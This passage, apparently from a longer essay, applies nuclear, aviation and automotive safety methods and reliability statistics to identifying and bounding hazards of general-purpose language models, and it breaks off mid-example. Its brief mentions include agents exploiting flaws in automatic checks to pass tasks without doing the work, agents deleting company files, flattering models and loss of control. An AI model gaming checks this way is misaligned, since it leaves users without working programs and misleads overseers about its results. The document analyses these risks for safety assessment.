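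Whether the design broke any rule remains disputed. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) states that the reliance on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. In a draft review written after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no violations. US rules require that any failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable". The standard is lower for failures with milder effects, so much depended on the failure being classified as "major".

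### Preparing for events outside the design basis

After Fukushima, nuclear regulators put more weight on events that exceed the design basis. In 2019 the NRC adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.155, that requires US plants to have a strategy for losing all AC power together with normal access to the water that carries away their heat. The strategy must work for every reactor on a site at once. It must maintain or restore cooling of the reactor core and the spent fuel, and keep the containment working, with outside help for as long as necessary. Much of this depends on portable pumps and generators.

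The strategy starts from what the plant has lost, so it can help against floods, storms or earthquakes that nobody predicted. But plants only have to protect the portable equipment against natural events as large as those in the original design basis, so an event far beyond that level could damage the equipment too. The NRC handled newer estimates of floods and earthquakes in a separate process.

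Since 2012, the IAEA's design standards have included design extension conditions, which are accidents that designers must consider even though they are more severe than the design basis accidents or involve additional failures. The most severe include melting of the core. Designers may analyse these conditions with realistic values, whereas they usually choose pessimistic ones for design basis accidents. This makes it affordable to plan for a severe accident without building the whole plant as though such accidents were routine.

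Engineers also look for cliff-edge effects, in which a small change in some quantity abruptly makes the plant's condition much worse. A wave just below the top of a seawall does no damage behind it, but a somewhat higher one may flood every generator. To find this point, analysts increase the wave height beyond its design value and note the height at which several functions fail together. Engineers can then raise the generators or seal the rooms. This analysis would have been useful at Fukushima, where the experts were still discussing whether a 15-metre wave was credible. They could have learned what such a wave would do, and how cheaply they could limit the damage, before they agreed on its likelihood.

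Many countries also require periodic safety reviews, typically every ten years, in which the operator compares the plant with current knowledge and standards. Japan had no requirement to reassess external hazards systematically when the tsunami struck. But a review would not have been enough on its own, since TEPCO had already calculated the right tsunami height. The IAEA therefore recommends periodic re-evaluation and prompt corrective or interim measures.

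Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two types of resilience, by which they mean a system's capacity to return to its original state after a shock. Type 1 is resilience to events in the design basis, and engineers can often achieve it with spare equipment and fault tolerance. Type 2 is resilience to events, threats and uses beyond the design basis. Some of these are known threats that people have ignored or judged not credible, like the 15-metre tsunami, and others are unknown.

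Type 2 is much harder to achieve and can conflict with Type 1. A more varied and interconnected system with more resources may cope better with surprises, but it costs more and may handle expected events less well. Close connections can also spread a failure, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn against resilience measures that tighten them. They want AI developers to plan for recovery as well as prevention, though some losses, such as the disclosure of a secret, are permanent.

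### A change that leaves no record

Neither system had a fixed design basis in practice. The estimate of the hazard changed at Fukushima, and Boeing changed the aircraft. In each case, however, somebody had a document that should have prompted action. For Fukushima it was a tsunami calculation, and for Boeing it was a revised requirements document. Regulators can attach duties to such documents. For instance, 10 CFR 50.59 requires US reactor operators to check their own proposed changes against the safety analysis.

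A language model can gain an ability without anyone producing such a document. Users discovered chain-of-thought prompting, for instance, with existing models. A company that runs its model as an online service may have the relevant prompts in its logs, but they look like all the others until somebody notices what they achieve. If the weights are public, the company has no logs of the prompts people run on their own machines.

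This difference does not apply to every gain. When a developer changes how its product stores a model's reasoning, it knows about the change, and its position is close to Boeing's in March 2016. Physical systems can also contain behaviour that nobody has noticed. In June 2016 a Boeing test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his adjustments to the stabilizer. Engineers could trace this to the angle of attack at which the software switched on, and they proposed a higher threshold, whereas the developer of a language model usually has no such setting to find.

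The nuclear approach to unforeseen events also depends on knowing which functions must be preserved. Reactor operators can prepare for accidents with unknown causes because a short list of functions, chiefly cooling and containment, covers most of what matters for safety. A general-purpose model has no single stated use, so its developers would first have to work out which outcomes such a list should cover.

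## Can the hazards of a general-purpose model be listed in advance?

A failure modes table lists the ways a part can fail to do its job. When users find a new ability in a released model, the model is usually still doing its job as well. The new ability can be a hazard without anything having failed, so people filling in the table have no reason to look for it.

The table below applies the approach of the pump example to a coding assistant, a model that writes and corrects programs on request. It has one column for a wrong output and one for an ability missing from the developer's list.

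| Entry | Wrong output | Unlisted ability |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Write a search form for a shop's website | Find and repair faults in a program |
| Failure mode | The form runs whatever visitors type as a database command | None; the assistant finds the faults |
| Mechanism | Many programs in the training text have the same flaw | The skill that finds faults to repair also finds faults to exploit |
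| Effect on the program | Visitors can read other customers' records | None |
| Effect outside it | The shop leaks personal data | A user breaks into a company that runs the same program |
| Provision | Code review, automatic scans, tests with hostile input | None, until somebody thinks of the entry |

An engineer could complete the wrong-output column before release, because programmers know how code commonly goes wrong and the provisions work even if the engineer guesses the mechanism wrong. Nothing in the description of the job would lead the engineer to the other column, which is easy to write today only because so many people have used models to look for security holes.

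Engineers sometimes ask what happens when a part does too much, as when they set a maximum flow for auxiliary feedwater. Chemical engineers review each pipe using prompts such as "more", "as well as" and "other than". "More" means more of a known fluid, and the connected tanks limit what else could enter the pipe. A language model has no comparable limit on what "other than" might include.

A developer can also require the model to refuse dangerous requests. Helping with an attack then counts as a failure, and testers can measure how often it happens. However, the developer must first decide which requests are dangerous, and that requires the list of hazards it doesn't have. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that misuse can begin with a system that works as intended. They call their study a failure-mode analysis but do not apply the standard engineering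 method or score how often each failure might occur.

### Capability lists in place of design basis events

Most developers of advanced models list only a few dangerous abilities, set a level for each, and state which safeguards they will apply if a model reaches it. They publish these policies as frontier safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of companies promised to write such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve developers monitor two to four areas of risk. The usual ones are cyber attack, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI, which includes models that automate AI research.

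The levels work somewhat like design basis events, such as a postulated flood, in that the developer chooses a severe case and prepares safeguards to match. Meta, for example, describes a model that can break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is a model that produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

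Analysts can rank hazards within one area, since a model that can defeat a well-defended network can presumably defeat a poorly defended one. The ranking does not extend to other areas. For example, filters that stop every request about nerve agents do not prevent a model from manipulating voters, even mildly.

Developers give few reasons for their choice of risk areas. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for inclusion, such as that a risk be plausible, severe, measurable and new, but they do not explain why the areas they left out fail to meet them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks and risks from autonomous models because it considers research on their likelihood immature. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi reasoned similarly when they took the absence of tsunami records as support for assuming a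 low wave. Requiring that risks be measurable has the same weakness, because nobody can measure an undiscovered ability.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that the Seoul commitments consider worst cases without explaining how they were chosen. Studies of AI in healthcare, law and education have identified quite different hazards, including unfair treatment and economic harm. Even a minor risk may become intolerable when a model repeats it on a vast scale. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want an open, systematic assessment of hazards across many applications.

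### The European list

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models and combines a fixed list with a procedure for extending it. Every developer that signs must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
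- loss of control
- large-scale cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation

The drafters derived these from broad types of risk, the characteristics and possible sources of such risks, and international practice. The result is close to the lists developers had already chosen.

Each developer must then list further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including incidents and near misses. Next it examines the nature and sources of each risk. The Code gives 37 examples of possible sources, including the ability to use tools, a tendency to collude with other models, and the number of users. The developer uses this analysis to decide which risks are systemic, the Code's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

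This procedure can catch more hazards than a fixed list, but it covers only systemic risks. A systemic risk must depend on abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly, and be able to spread widely. The insecure search form would probably not qualify, because much weaker models make the same mistake. A developer could follow the Code and still leave such hazards to other laws or to whoever builds the application.

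The rules are also stricter for the four named risks. For each, the developer must define measurable levels of ability, including at least one level that its model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. The developer must also include a safety margin, partly because the model's abilities may improve after the assessment.

### How new entries reach the list

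Engineers often list the hazards that need attention in a hazard log, which can be linked to the actions people must take. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers already publish much of the information needed for such a log in test results, blog posts and the reports that accompany new models. The important question is whether a discovery after release obliges the developer to change its list of hazards and its tests.

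Few frameworks contain such an obligation. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers on whether they feed newly identified risks back into their risk models. Ten scored between 0%, meaning the framework does not mention the practice, and 10%, meaning it barely does. Meta scored highest, at 75%. Its framework allows for entirely new areas of risk and commits the company to designing new tests for them, but the process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end. A model that performs most of the steps and leaves one to a human expert might not trigger it.

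Developers also promise little active searching for unknown risks. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on searching before release, and the other three scored at most 10%. Meta and Cohere scored 50% for having some process to identify new risks after release, though Meta does not state how often it holds its workshops and Cohere concentrates on security vulnerabilities. Most of the others scored 10% or less. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers or cheaper ways to draw out its abilities.

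Some frameworks have become less specific over time. An early version of OpenAI's included a workstream for finding new categories of risk and stated that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete. Google DeepMind once named the evidence it would use to check its safeguards after release, including misuse incidents and updated threat models. A later version of its framework refers only to "post-market monitoring".

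These scores measure written commitments, and a developer may do more than it promises. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but the evaluation covered only the frameworks. Anthropic replaced the assessed version of its framework in February 2026. The scores also involve judgement, and SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write G42's framework. Still, the gap is large, and if a company hasn't committed to a practice in writing, it can drop that practice without anyone outside noticing.

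The European Code is more demanding on this point. After release, developers must gather information about their models' abilities from sources such as user feedback, public forums, bug bounties and outside evaluators, and take it into account when they identify risks. They must also reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a model has developed materially different abilities. Under such a rule, a discovery by users can lead developers to write the document that was missing when chain-of-thought prompting spread.

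A weakness of the procedure is that the Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour as part of analysing a risk the developer has already identified. Testers studying cyber attacks may find unexpected hacking skills, but they have less reason to examine the model's knowledge of, say, financial markets. Finding unexpected abilities outside the identified risks depends more on monitoring after release.

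The Code names four risks, and only a revision of the Code can add to them. Its chairs recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. When the European Commission published the final text, the chairs also warned that nobody at the Commission's AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a unit to do it.

### Listing losses instead of causes

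Even a well-maintained list of abilities may have gaps, because a model's situation varies with the user's purpose, the subject, the tools, the scaffold, the length of the task and the other systems involved, and conditions that are harmless separately may be harmful in combination. The number of such dimensions made Bloomfield and Rushby doubt whether bounding events could cover AI applications.

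One answer is to list the possible losses, which are far fewer than their causes. They include people dying, a hospital losing power, criminals stealing money or records, and a population losing the means to remove its government. A new prompting technique may open another route to one of these losses without adding to the list. Some safety engineers already use system-theoretic process analysis, a method associated with Nancy Leveson of MIT, in which they first agree on the unacceptable losses and then work back to the conditions that could produce them. Meta's framework similarly starts with catastrophic outcomes and then moves to possible causal pathways.

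This makes the inventory more stable, but somebody still has to decide which losses count. xAI sets its line for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask what these thresholds imply for a model trained towards a badly specified goal. It seems odd to call that fault a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Such thresholds can also exclude psychological harm from models that flatter their users. Feakins and colleagues think it is unclear which hazardous events belong on a frontier model's list and who should choose them.

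A list of losses is also harder to act on. Nuclear operators can bring in portable pumps whatever has stopped the cooling, but the ways a language model could lead to a large theft share no single step that the developer controls. Some losses do depend on a step that someone else can check. For example, a person who plans to make a weapon needs materials, and suppliers can check orders regardless of which model helped with the plan. For most losses, though, developers need to know something about the causes before they can choose a safeguard.

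### Known and unknown scenarios

Carmakers face a version of this problem with automated driving. A car can cause an accident even when every component works as designed, for example because its camera cannot recognise an unusual object. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of harm under the name "safety of the intended functionality". A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic components.

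ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios according to whether engineers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. For an automatic braking system the grid might look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses a dry road in daylight, and the car stops | Low sun blinds the camera |
| Unknown | Odd combinations of weather, road and traffic that nobody has tried, but that the car would handle | A person carrying a large mirror, whom the car would not recognise |

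Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car may operate. They might add radar, or switch the function off in low sun. To find unknown unsafe scenarios, they combine conditions in simulation, drive test cars on public roads and study reports from cars already sold. Once they find a scenario, they can treat it. They never find them all, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

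The grid partly suits AI models because it treats the list of hazards as incomplete, which gives engineers a reason to keep searching. It also covers harm that occurs without a broken part. But most of the hazards it was made for are shortcomings, such as a camera that detects too little. The standard comes closest to covering unexpected abilities in its treatment of misuse, which is limited to misuse that is reasonably foreseeable. That includes a driver falling asleep at the wheel of a partly automated car, but a use that depends on an undiscovered ability is much less foreseeable.

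Whether a scenario is safe also changes less often for cars. A car that brakes correctly for a pedestrian in daylight should still do so next month, unless somebody changes the car. With a language model, a request for a synthesis can go from known safe to unsafe when someone connects the model to laboratory equipment, as the chemists did with GPT-4, while the developer's records still list the request as safe.

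### Estimating what is missing

Developers cannot count hazards they have not found, but they can sometimes estimate how often they will meet a new one. The Good-Turing method makes this estimate from the number of types seen exactly once. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking. Ecologists use it to estimate what share of uncaught animals belong to unrecorded species.

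Suppose a developer has 500 incident reports and has sorted them into types, such as leaked records or instructions for a scam. Forty of the types appear only once. The chance that the next report is of a new type is then about

40 / 500 = 0.08, or 8%.

To see why, suppose that any one of the 500 reports had arrived last. Its type would have been new only if none of the other 499 reports shared it, which is true of 40 of the 500.

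The same result follows from algebra. If a type has probability p, it appears exactly once among n reports with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all types gives the expected number of types seen once. Dividing by n leaves the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that a report belongs to a type absent from the n − 1 reports before it. The developer can therefore estimate this probability without knowing how many types exist or how common each is.

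With 500 reports the estimate is moderately precise. If another 20 types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 11%. The developer could repeat the calculation as reports came in. If 1,000 reports included only ten types seen once, the estimate would fall to 1%, which would be some evidence that the inventory was becoming more complete.

The figure depends on how people sort the reports. If the developer merged the 40 single reports into ten broader types of four reports each, no type would appear only once and the estimate would drop to zero, even though the model hadn't changed. The figure also doesn't measure severity. The 8% might consist of trivial complaints or include a route to mass casualties. And it covers only harms that somebody reports, and an attacker who has found a useful new ability is unlikely to report it.

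The deeper assumption is that the next report comes from the same mixture of users, tasks and models as the previous 500. Suppose a new scaffold becomes popular and soon accounts for a fifth of all reports. Half of the incidents it causes are of types that nobody has seen. The chance that the next report is new becomes

0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.164,

or about 16%, twice the estimate. The old reports contain no information about the 0.5, because they come from a time before the scaffold existed. A larger collection would not help. With 50,000 old reports the developer would have a very precise estimate of a quantity that no longer applied.

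Successful repairs also distort the calculation. Suppose the developer fixed every type of incident it had seen and nothing else changed. The next 500 uses that would have caused incidents before the repairs would then produce only about 40 reports, all of new types. The model would be much safer, yet the chance that the next report was of a new type would have risen from 8% to 100%.

The estimate can still serve as an alarm, but only after the incidents have happened. A developer that expects about eight new types of incident in the next 100 reports and receives 16 has good reason to suspect that its users or its model have changed.

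## How much testing would it take to establish a failure rate?

Once a developer has defined a failure, such as revealing a customer's records, it can run the model many times and count how often the failure happens. For the most serious failures, the count may well be zero. A count of zero puts a likely upper limit on the failure rate, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

Let p be the probability of failure on one trial, and suppose that p never changes and that the trials are independent. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

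1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that fails on average once in 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a test of 1,000 queries. It passes the other 37% of the time, so a clean test of that length is weak evidence for a rate below one in 1,000. For a stronger claim, testers look for the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

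When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which says that if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test of this kind, which the owner of a nuclear reactor planned for the software that shuts the reactor down. The target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. That is modest for a reactor, but there were other defences, including a simple backup system without software. For 99% confidence, the software had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If it failed once and the testers carried on, they would need 6,636 demands in total.

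In practice the regulator would insist on a repair and a new test. Littlewood and Wright warn against repeating the original test, because even an unrepaired system will pass by luck if it is tested often enough. Under their rule, a failure on the 1,000th demand lengthens the next test to 5,635 demands.

### Ten billion hours

Aircraft software has much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked at NASA and considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is

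10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours,

or more than a million years. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years, on average, to see the first failure. By the rule of three, a clean test that gave 95% confidence would take three times as long.

The target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is less extreme than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If one critical system on each aircraft fails at that rate, the fleet has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the total risk is higher.

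Repairing the faults found during the test improves the software, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. After 40 failures in one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 71.

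Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. A flight control system handles about ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight contains 360,000 chances to fail, and the tolerable failure rate per input is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that receives one input a day has very few chances to fail in the same period. If testers can run each of its inputs in a tenth of a second, they need only 1.3 years instead of a million. Butler and Finelli consider this of little use for aircraft, because designers can't slow down the controls. They also note that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

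### Three billion queries

A language model that answers separate questions is closer to the exception. To bound its failure rate at 10⁻⁹ per query with 95% confidence, a developer needs about three billion queries without a failure. At 1,000 queries a second, that takes

3,000,000,000 / 1,000 = 3,000,000 seconds,

or about 35 days. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per answer, it would cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford.

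The number of trials is still an obstacle for long tasks. If each trial took an agent an hour, 1,000 agents would need about 340 years. The target may also be too lenient for a popular product, because a service that answers a billion queries a day at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would fail about once a day.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and observed that faster, cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible. Confidence was then increasingly limited by other doubts, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method of judging the results. Tests of a language model raise the same doubts.

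Somebody has to judge three billion answers. A person who judged one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would get through 120,000, so the work would occupy 25,000 people for a year. A second model could do it much faster. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in a million, people could easily check the 3,000 flagged answers. Missed failures are a bigger problem. A judge that missed half of all failures at random would double the bound to 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the judge always missed one type of failure, the test could not bound the rate of that type, however many queries the developer ran. A judge would have particular trouble spotting an ability that nobody had put on the hazard list, because it would have no description of what to look for.

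The test queries must also match real use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the two distributions be identical, because a very small difference can invalidate the result. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating records given to a new customer usually leave that mode out. If the customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail each time, despite its excellent record.

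Similarly, suppose a language model always fails on one type of prompt, which makes up one in ten billion test queries. A test of three billion queries has a 74% chance of missing it. If users then send such prompts once in every million queries, the real failure rate is 1,000 times the bound. A new scaffold could cause such a shift by sending prompts that people rarely write, and an attacker would search for prompts that make the model fail.

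Finally, the developer must keep the system fixed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points out that a reliability claim covers only the version tested, on the same hardware. The developer therefore could not change the model's weights, instructions or tools during the 35 days.

### Random answers and unknown inputs

Daniels and Tudor also object to the idea of a failure rate for software. A pump wears out, but a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those exact circumstances recur. Ladkin and Littlewood accept this but argue that probability still applies, because nobody knows when the program will receive an input on which it fails. They define the failure probability of a deterministic program as the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs in use.

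Some of Daniels and Tudor's examples pose a problem for any such estimate. A program that mishandles 29 February could run for almost four years without a failure and then fail the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each would not reveal the problem either, although the total running time is the same as for one copy running for a million hours. But these examples mostly violate conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood impose, such as a constant failure rate and identical inputs, so they are better evidence that the conditions are hard to meet than that failure rates are meaningless.

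A language model usually adds a second source of uncertainty, because it samples its answers at random. If w(x) is the share of real use that consists of prompt x, and q(x) is the chance that one sampled answer to x is a failure, then the overall failure rate is

p = Σ w(x) × q(x).

The developer can estimate q(x) for any one prompt by running that prompt repeatedly, but can't learn w(x) that way, because w(x) depends on what users will ask.

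The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always produces the same answer. Each q(x) is then either 0 or 1, but w(x) is as uncertain as before. A model that is safe on every tested prompt may still fail on a prompt that differs by one word.

Setting the temperature to zero can raise the failure rate. For example, a model might face ten equally common prompts that each call for a one-token answer. With ordinary sampling, it fails 60% of the time on one prompt and never on the others, so its overall failure rate is 6%. At temperature zero, it always fails on that one prompt, and the rate rises to 10%. If the model instead failed 6% of the time on each of the ten prompts, and the safe token was always the most probable one, temperature zero would lower the rate from 6%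 to zero.

Repeated sampling can also make a test look larger than it is. A developer could reach three billion queries by running 3,000 different prompts a million times each. If no answer failed, the developer would have strong evidence about those prompts. But it would have sampled only 3,000 of the possible prompts, so by the rule of three it could conclude only that at most about one in 1,000 prompts has a noticeable failure rate.

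### Copies that fail together

Engineers often improve reliability with spare equipment, and a developer might similarly ask three copies of a model and take a majority vote. Butler and Finelli work through this arrangement for three separately written programs. If each fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two of them fail on the same input with a probability of about

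3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹².

The engineers could therefore claim a tiny failure rate after testing each program only to 10⁻⁶. Experiments have contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

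Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, which makes a second program more likely to fail on it too. Suppose that two systems have the same chance q(x) of failing on input x, and that their failures are independent once the input is fixed. The probability that both fail on an input drawn from real use is the average of q(x)², which equals

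p² + the variance of q(x).

If q(x) is 0.001 for every input, its variance is zero and both systems fail together once in a million inputs. If both systems instead always fail on the same one input in 1,000 and never on the rest, each still has an average failure rate of 0.001, but they always fail together, so the second system adds no protection.

Copies of a language model have more in common than programs written by different teams, because they share the same weights. Sampling makes their answers differ, so a vote can remove errors that each copy makes only occasionally. Voting does little when most answers to a prompt are wrong, and at temperature zero three copies with the same prompt give the same answer. Butler and Finelli add that testing is a poor way to confirm independence at very low failure rates. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, testers who watched for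 100 years would probably see none.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three uses only the test results, while Bayesian inference also uses what an assessor knew beforehand. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over failure rates, and updates it with the results. When failures are very rare, even a long test adds little information, so the answer depends largely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts with one prior that represents complete ignorance and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should expect only a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one. To conclude after such a test that the median time to failure is a million hours, the assessor essentially has to believe that figure from the start.

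Few people could justify a complete prior distribution. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recommend conservative Bayesian inference instead, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 75% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the required bound after the test, and the assessor reports that figure.

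For a clean test, the worst case is easy to construct. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let b be the required bound, which is higher than ε. The worst prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, the rate within the favourable range at which a clean test is least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, the unacceptable rate at which a clean test is most likely. After n trials without failure, the confidence that the rate is below b is at least

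θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use an example with θ = 75%, ε = 10⁻⁵ and b = 10⁻⁴. With the same ε and b, the formula gives these test lengths for 95% confidence:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
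| 90% | 8,300 |

The rule of three requires about 30,000, so a weak initial belief doesn't reduce the testing needed, though a strong one can reduce it a lot. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the work by Zhao and colleagues, uses prior evidence to reduce the failure-free driving required from 275 million miles to 69 million when the goal is to match human drivers' fatality rate. The lower figure assumes an assessor who is already 90% confident that a car causes at most one fatal event in ten billion miles.

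That confidence needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, the verification of simple safety systems within the car, and the record of how many similar products that passed the same checks proved free of safety faults after long use. A developer would probably struggle to find comparable evidence for a whole language model, because new models replace old ones quickly and users have repeatedly found abilities in the old ones that testing had missed. A simple guard around the model might be easier to verify.

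The result is also conservative only for the claim the assessor chose. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior for a bound on the failure rate differs from the worst prior for getting through the next million uses without a failure, so an assessor who wants to make both claims has to do a separate calculation for each.

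If an assessor doubts that test results are independent, more clean tests can eventually reduce confidence. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a small chance that every result repeats the one before, perhaps because the tests are all too easy or the judge can't detect failures. If the results do repeat, a million successes in a row are about as likely as one. If instead the system is good and fails independently at a rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance of a million successes is only about one in 22,000. A long enough clean run therefore makes it more likely that something is wrong with the test.

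Salako and Zhao find that this doesn't happen if the system may be free of faults, since a perfect system would also run forever without failing. Some reactor protection software is simple enough to make that plausible. They don't expect it of self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning, and it is no more plausible for a general-purpose language model.

### Reliability figures for AI agents

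Published figures for AI agents are far from 10⁻⁹. METR reports time horizons for 50% and 80% success, so even at the stricter level the model fails one attempt in five. If failures were spread evenly over the 14-hour horizon that AISI found at 80% success in cybersecurity, the rate would be about 0.016 per hour. Butler and Finelli classify any rate above 0.001 per hour as low reliability.

The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the two fields count different things as failures. An agent that can't break into a network has failed the task but done no harm. A longer time horizon in hacking makes the model more reliable as a tool and may make it more dangerous.

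Newer work on agents measures several kinds of reliability separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), testers run each task several times and calculate a consistency score of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten runs scores 0.64, and one that succeeds in five of ten scores 0. An agent that fails every time scores the maximum of 1 because its results never vary, so the score means little without the success rate.

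The same paper measures safety by the share of tasks in which an agent breaks no rule, and scores the severity of any violations separately. Two agents may each break a rule in 1% of tasks, one by making trivial mistakes and the other by deleting a company's files. The first would get a severity score of 0.75 and the second 0. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as catastrophic, so developers need a separate bound for the catastrophic ones. If an agent completes 1,000 representative tasks without a catastrophic failure, the rule of three only bounds the catastrophic failure rate at about 0.3%.

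These rates also depend on how evaluators classify doubtful runs. Suppose an agent attempts 100 programming tasks, solves 60 as intended and fails 20. In the other 20, it exploits a flaw in the automatic check and passes without doing the work. The failure rate is 20% if the evaluators count those runs as successes, 40% if they count them as failures, and 25% if they discard them. A customer who wants working programs should use the 40% figure. Someone worried about agents that cheat would count only the 20 exploits, and would want to know what else the agent did in the 60 runs that appeared to go well.

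## Can rare failures be forecast from a small test?

The rule of three gives the same result for all clean tests of the same length, but testers can also measure how close the model came to failing. A query that produced a safe answer may have had a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used such near misses to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, whose models they studied.

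The method uses the elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows a specified behaviour, such as giving instructions for a chemical weapon. Most queries have a tiny p, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest values. A larger deployment contains a larger number of unusual queries, so its highest p tends to be higher. The method estimates how fast the highest p rises as the deployment grows.

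### From near misses to a forecast

1. Draw a test set of queries from the same distribution as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Sample many answers to each query. The share that shows the behaviour is the estimate of p.
3. Convert each p into an elicitation score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, they run from about the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000.
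5. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of all queries that score above ψ.
6. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert this score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which makes the line in step 5 approximately straight at high scores. They chose it partly by analogy with the regular way a model's average error falls as developers add training computation.

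A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has p = 0.0001 and the top 1-in-1,000 query has p = 0.001. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor, which here is 3/4:

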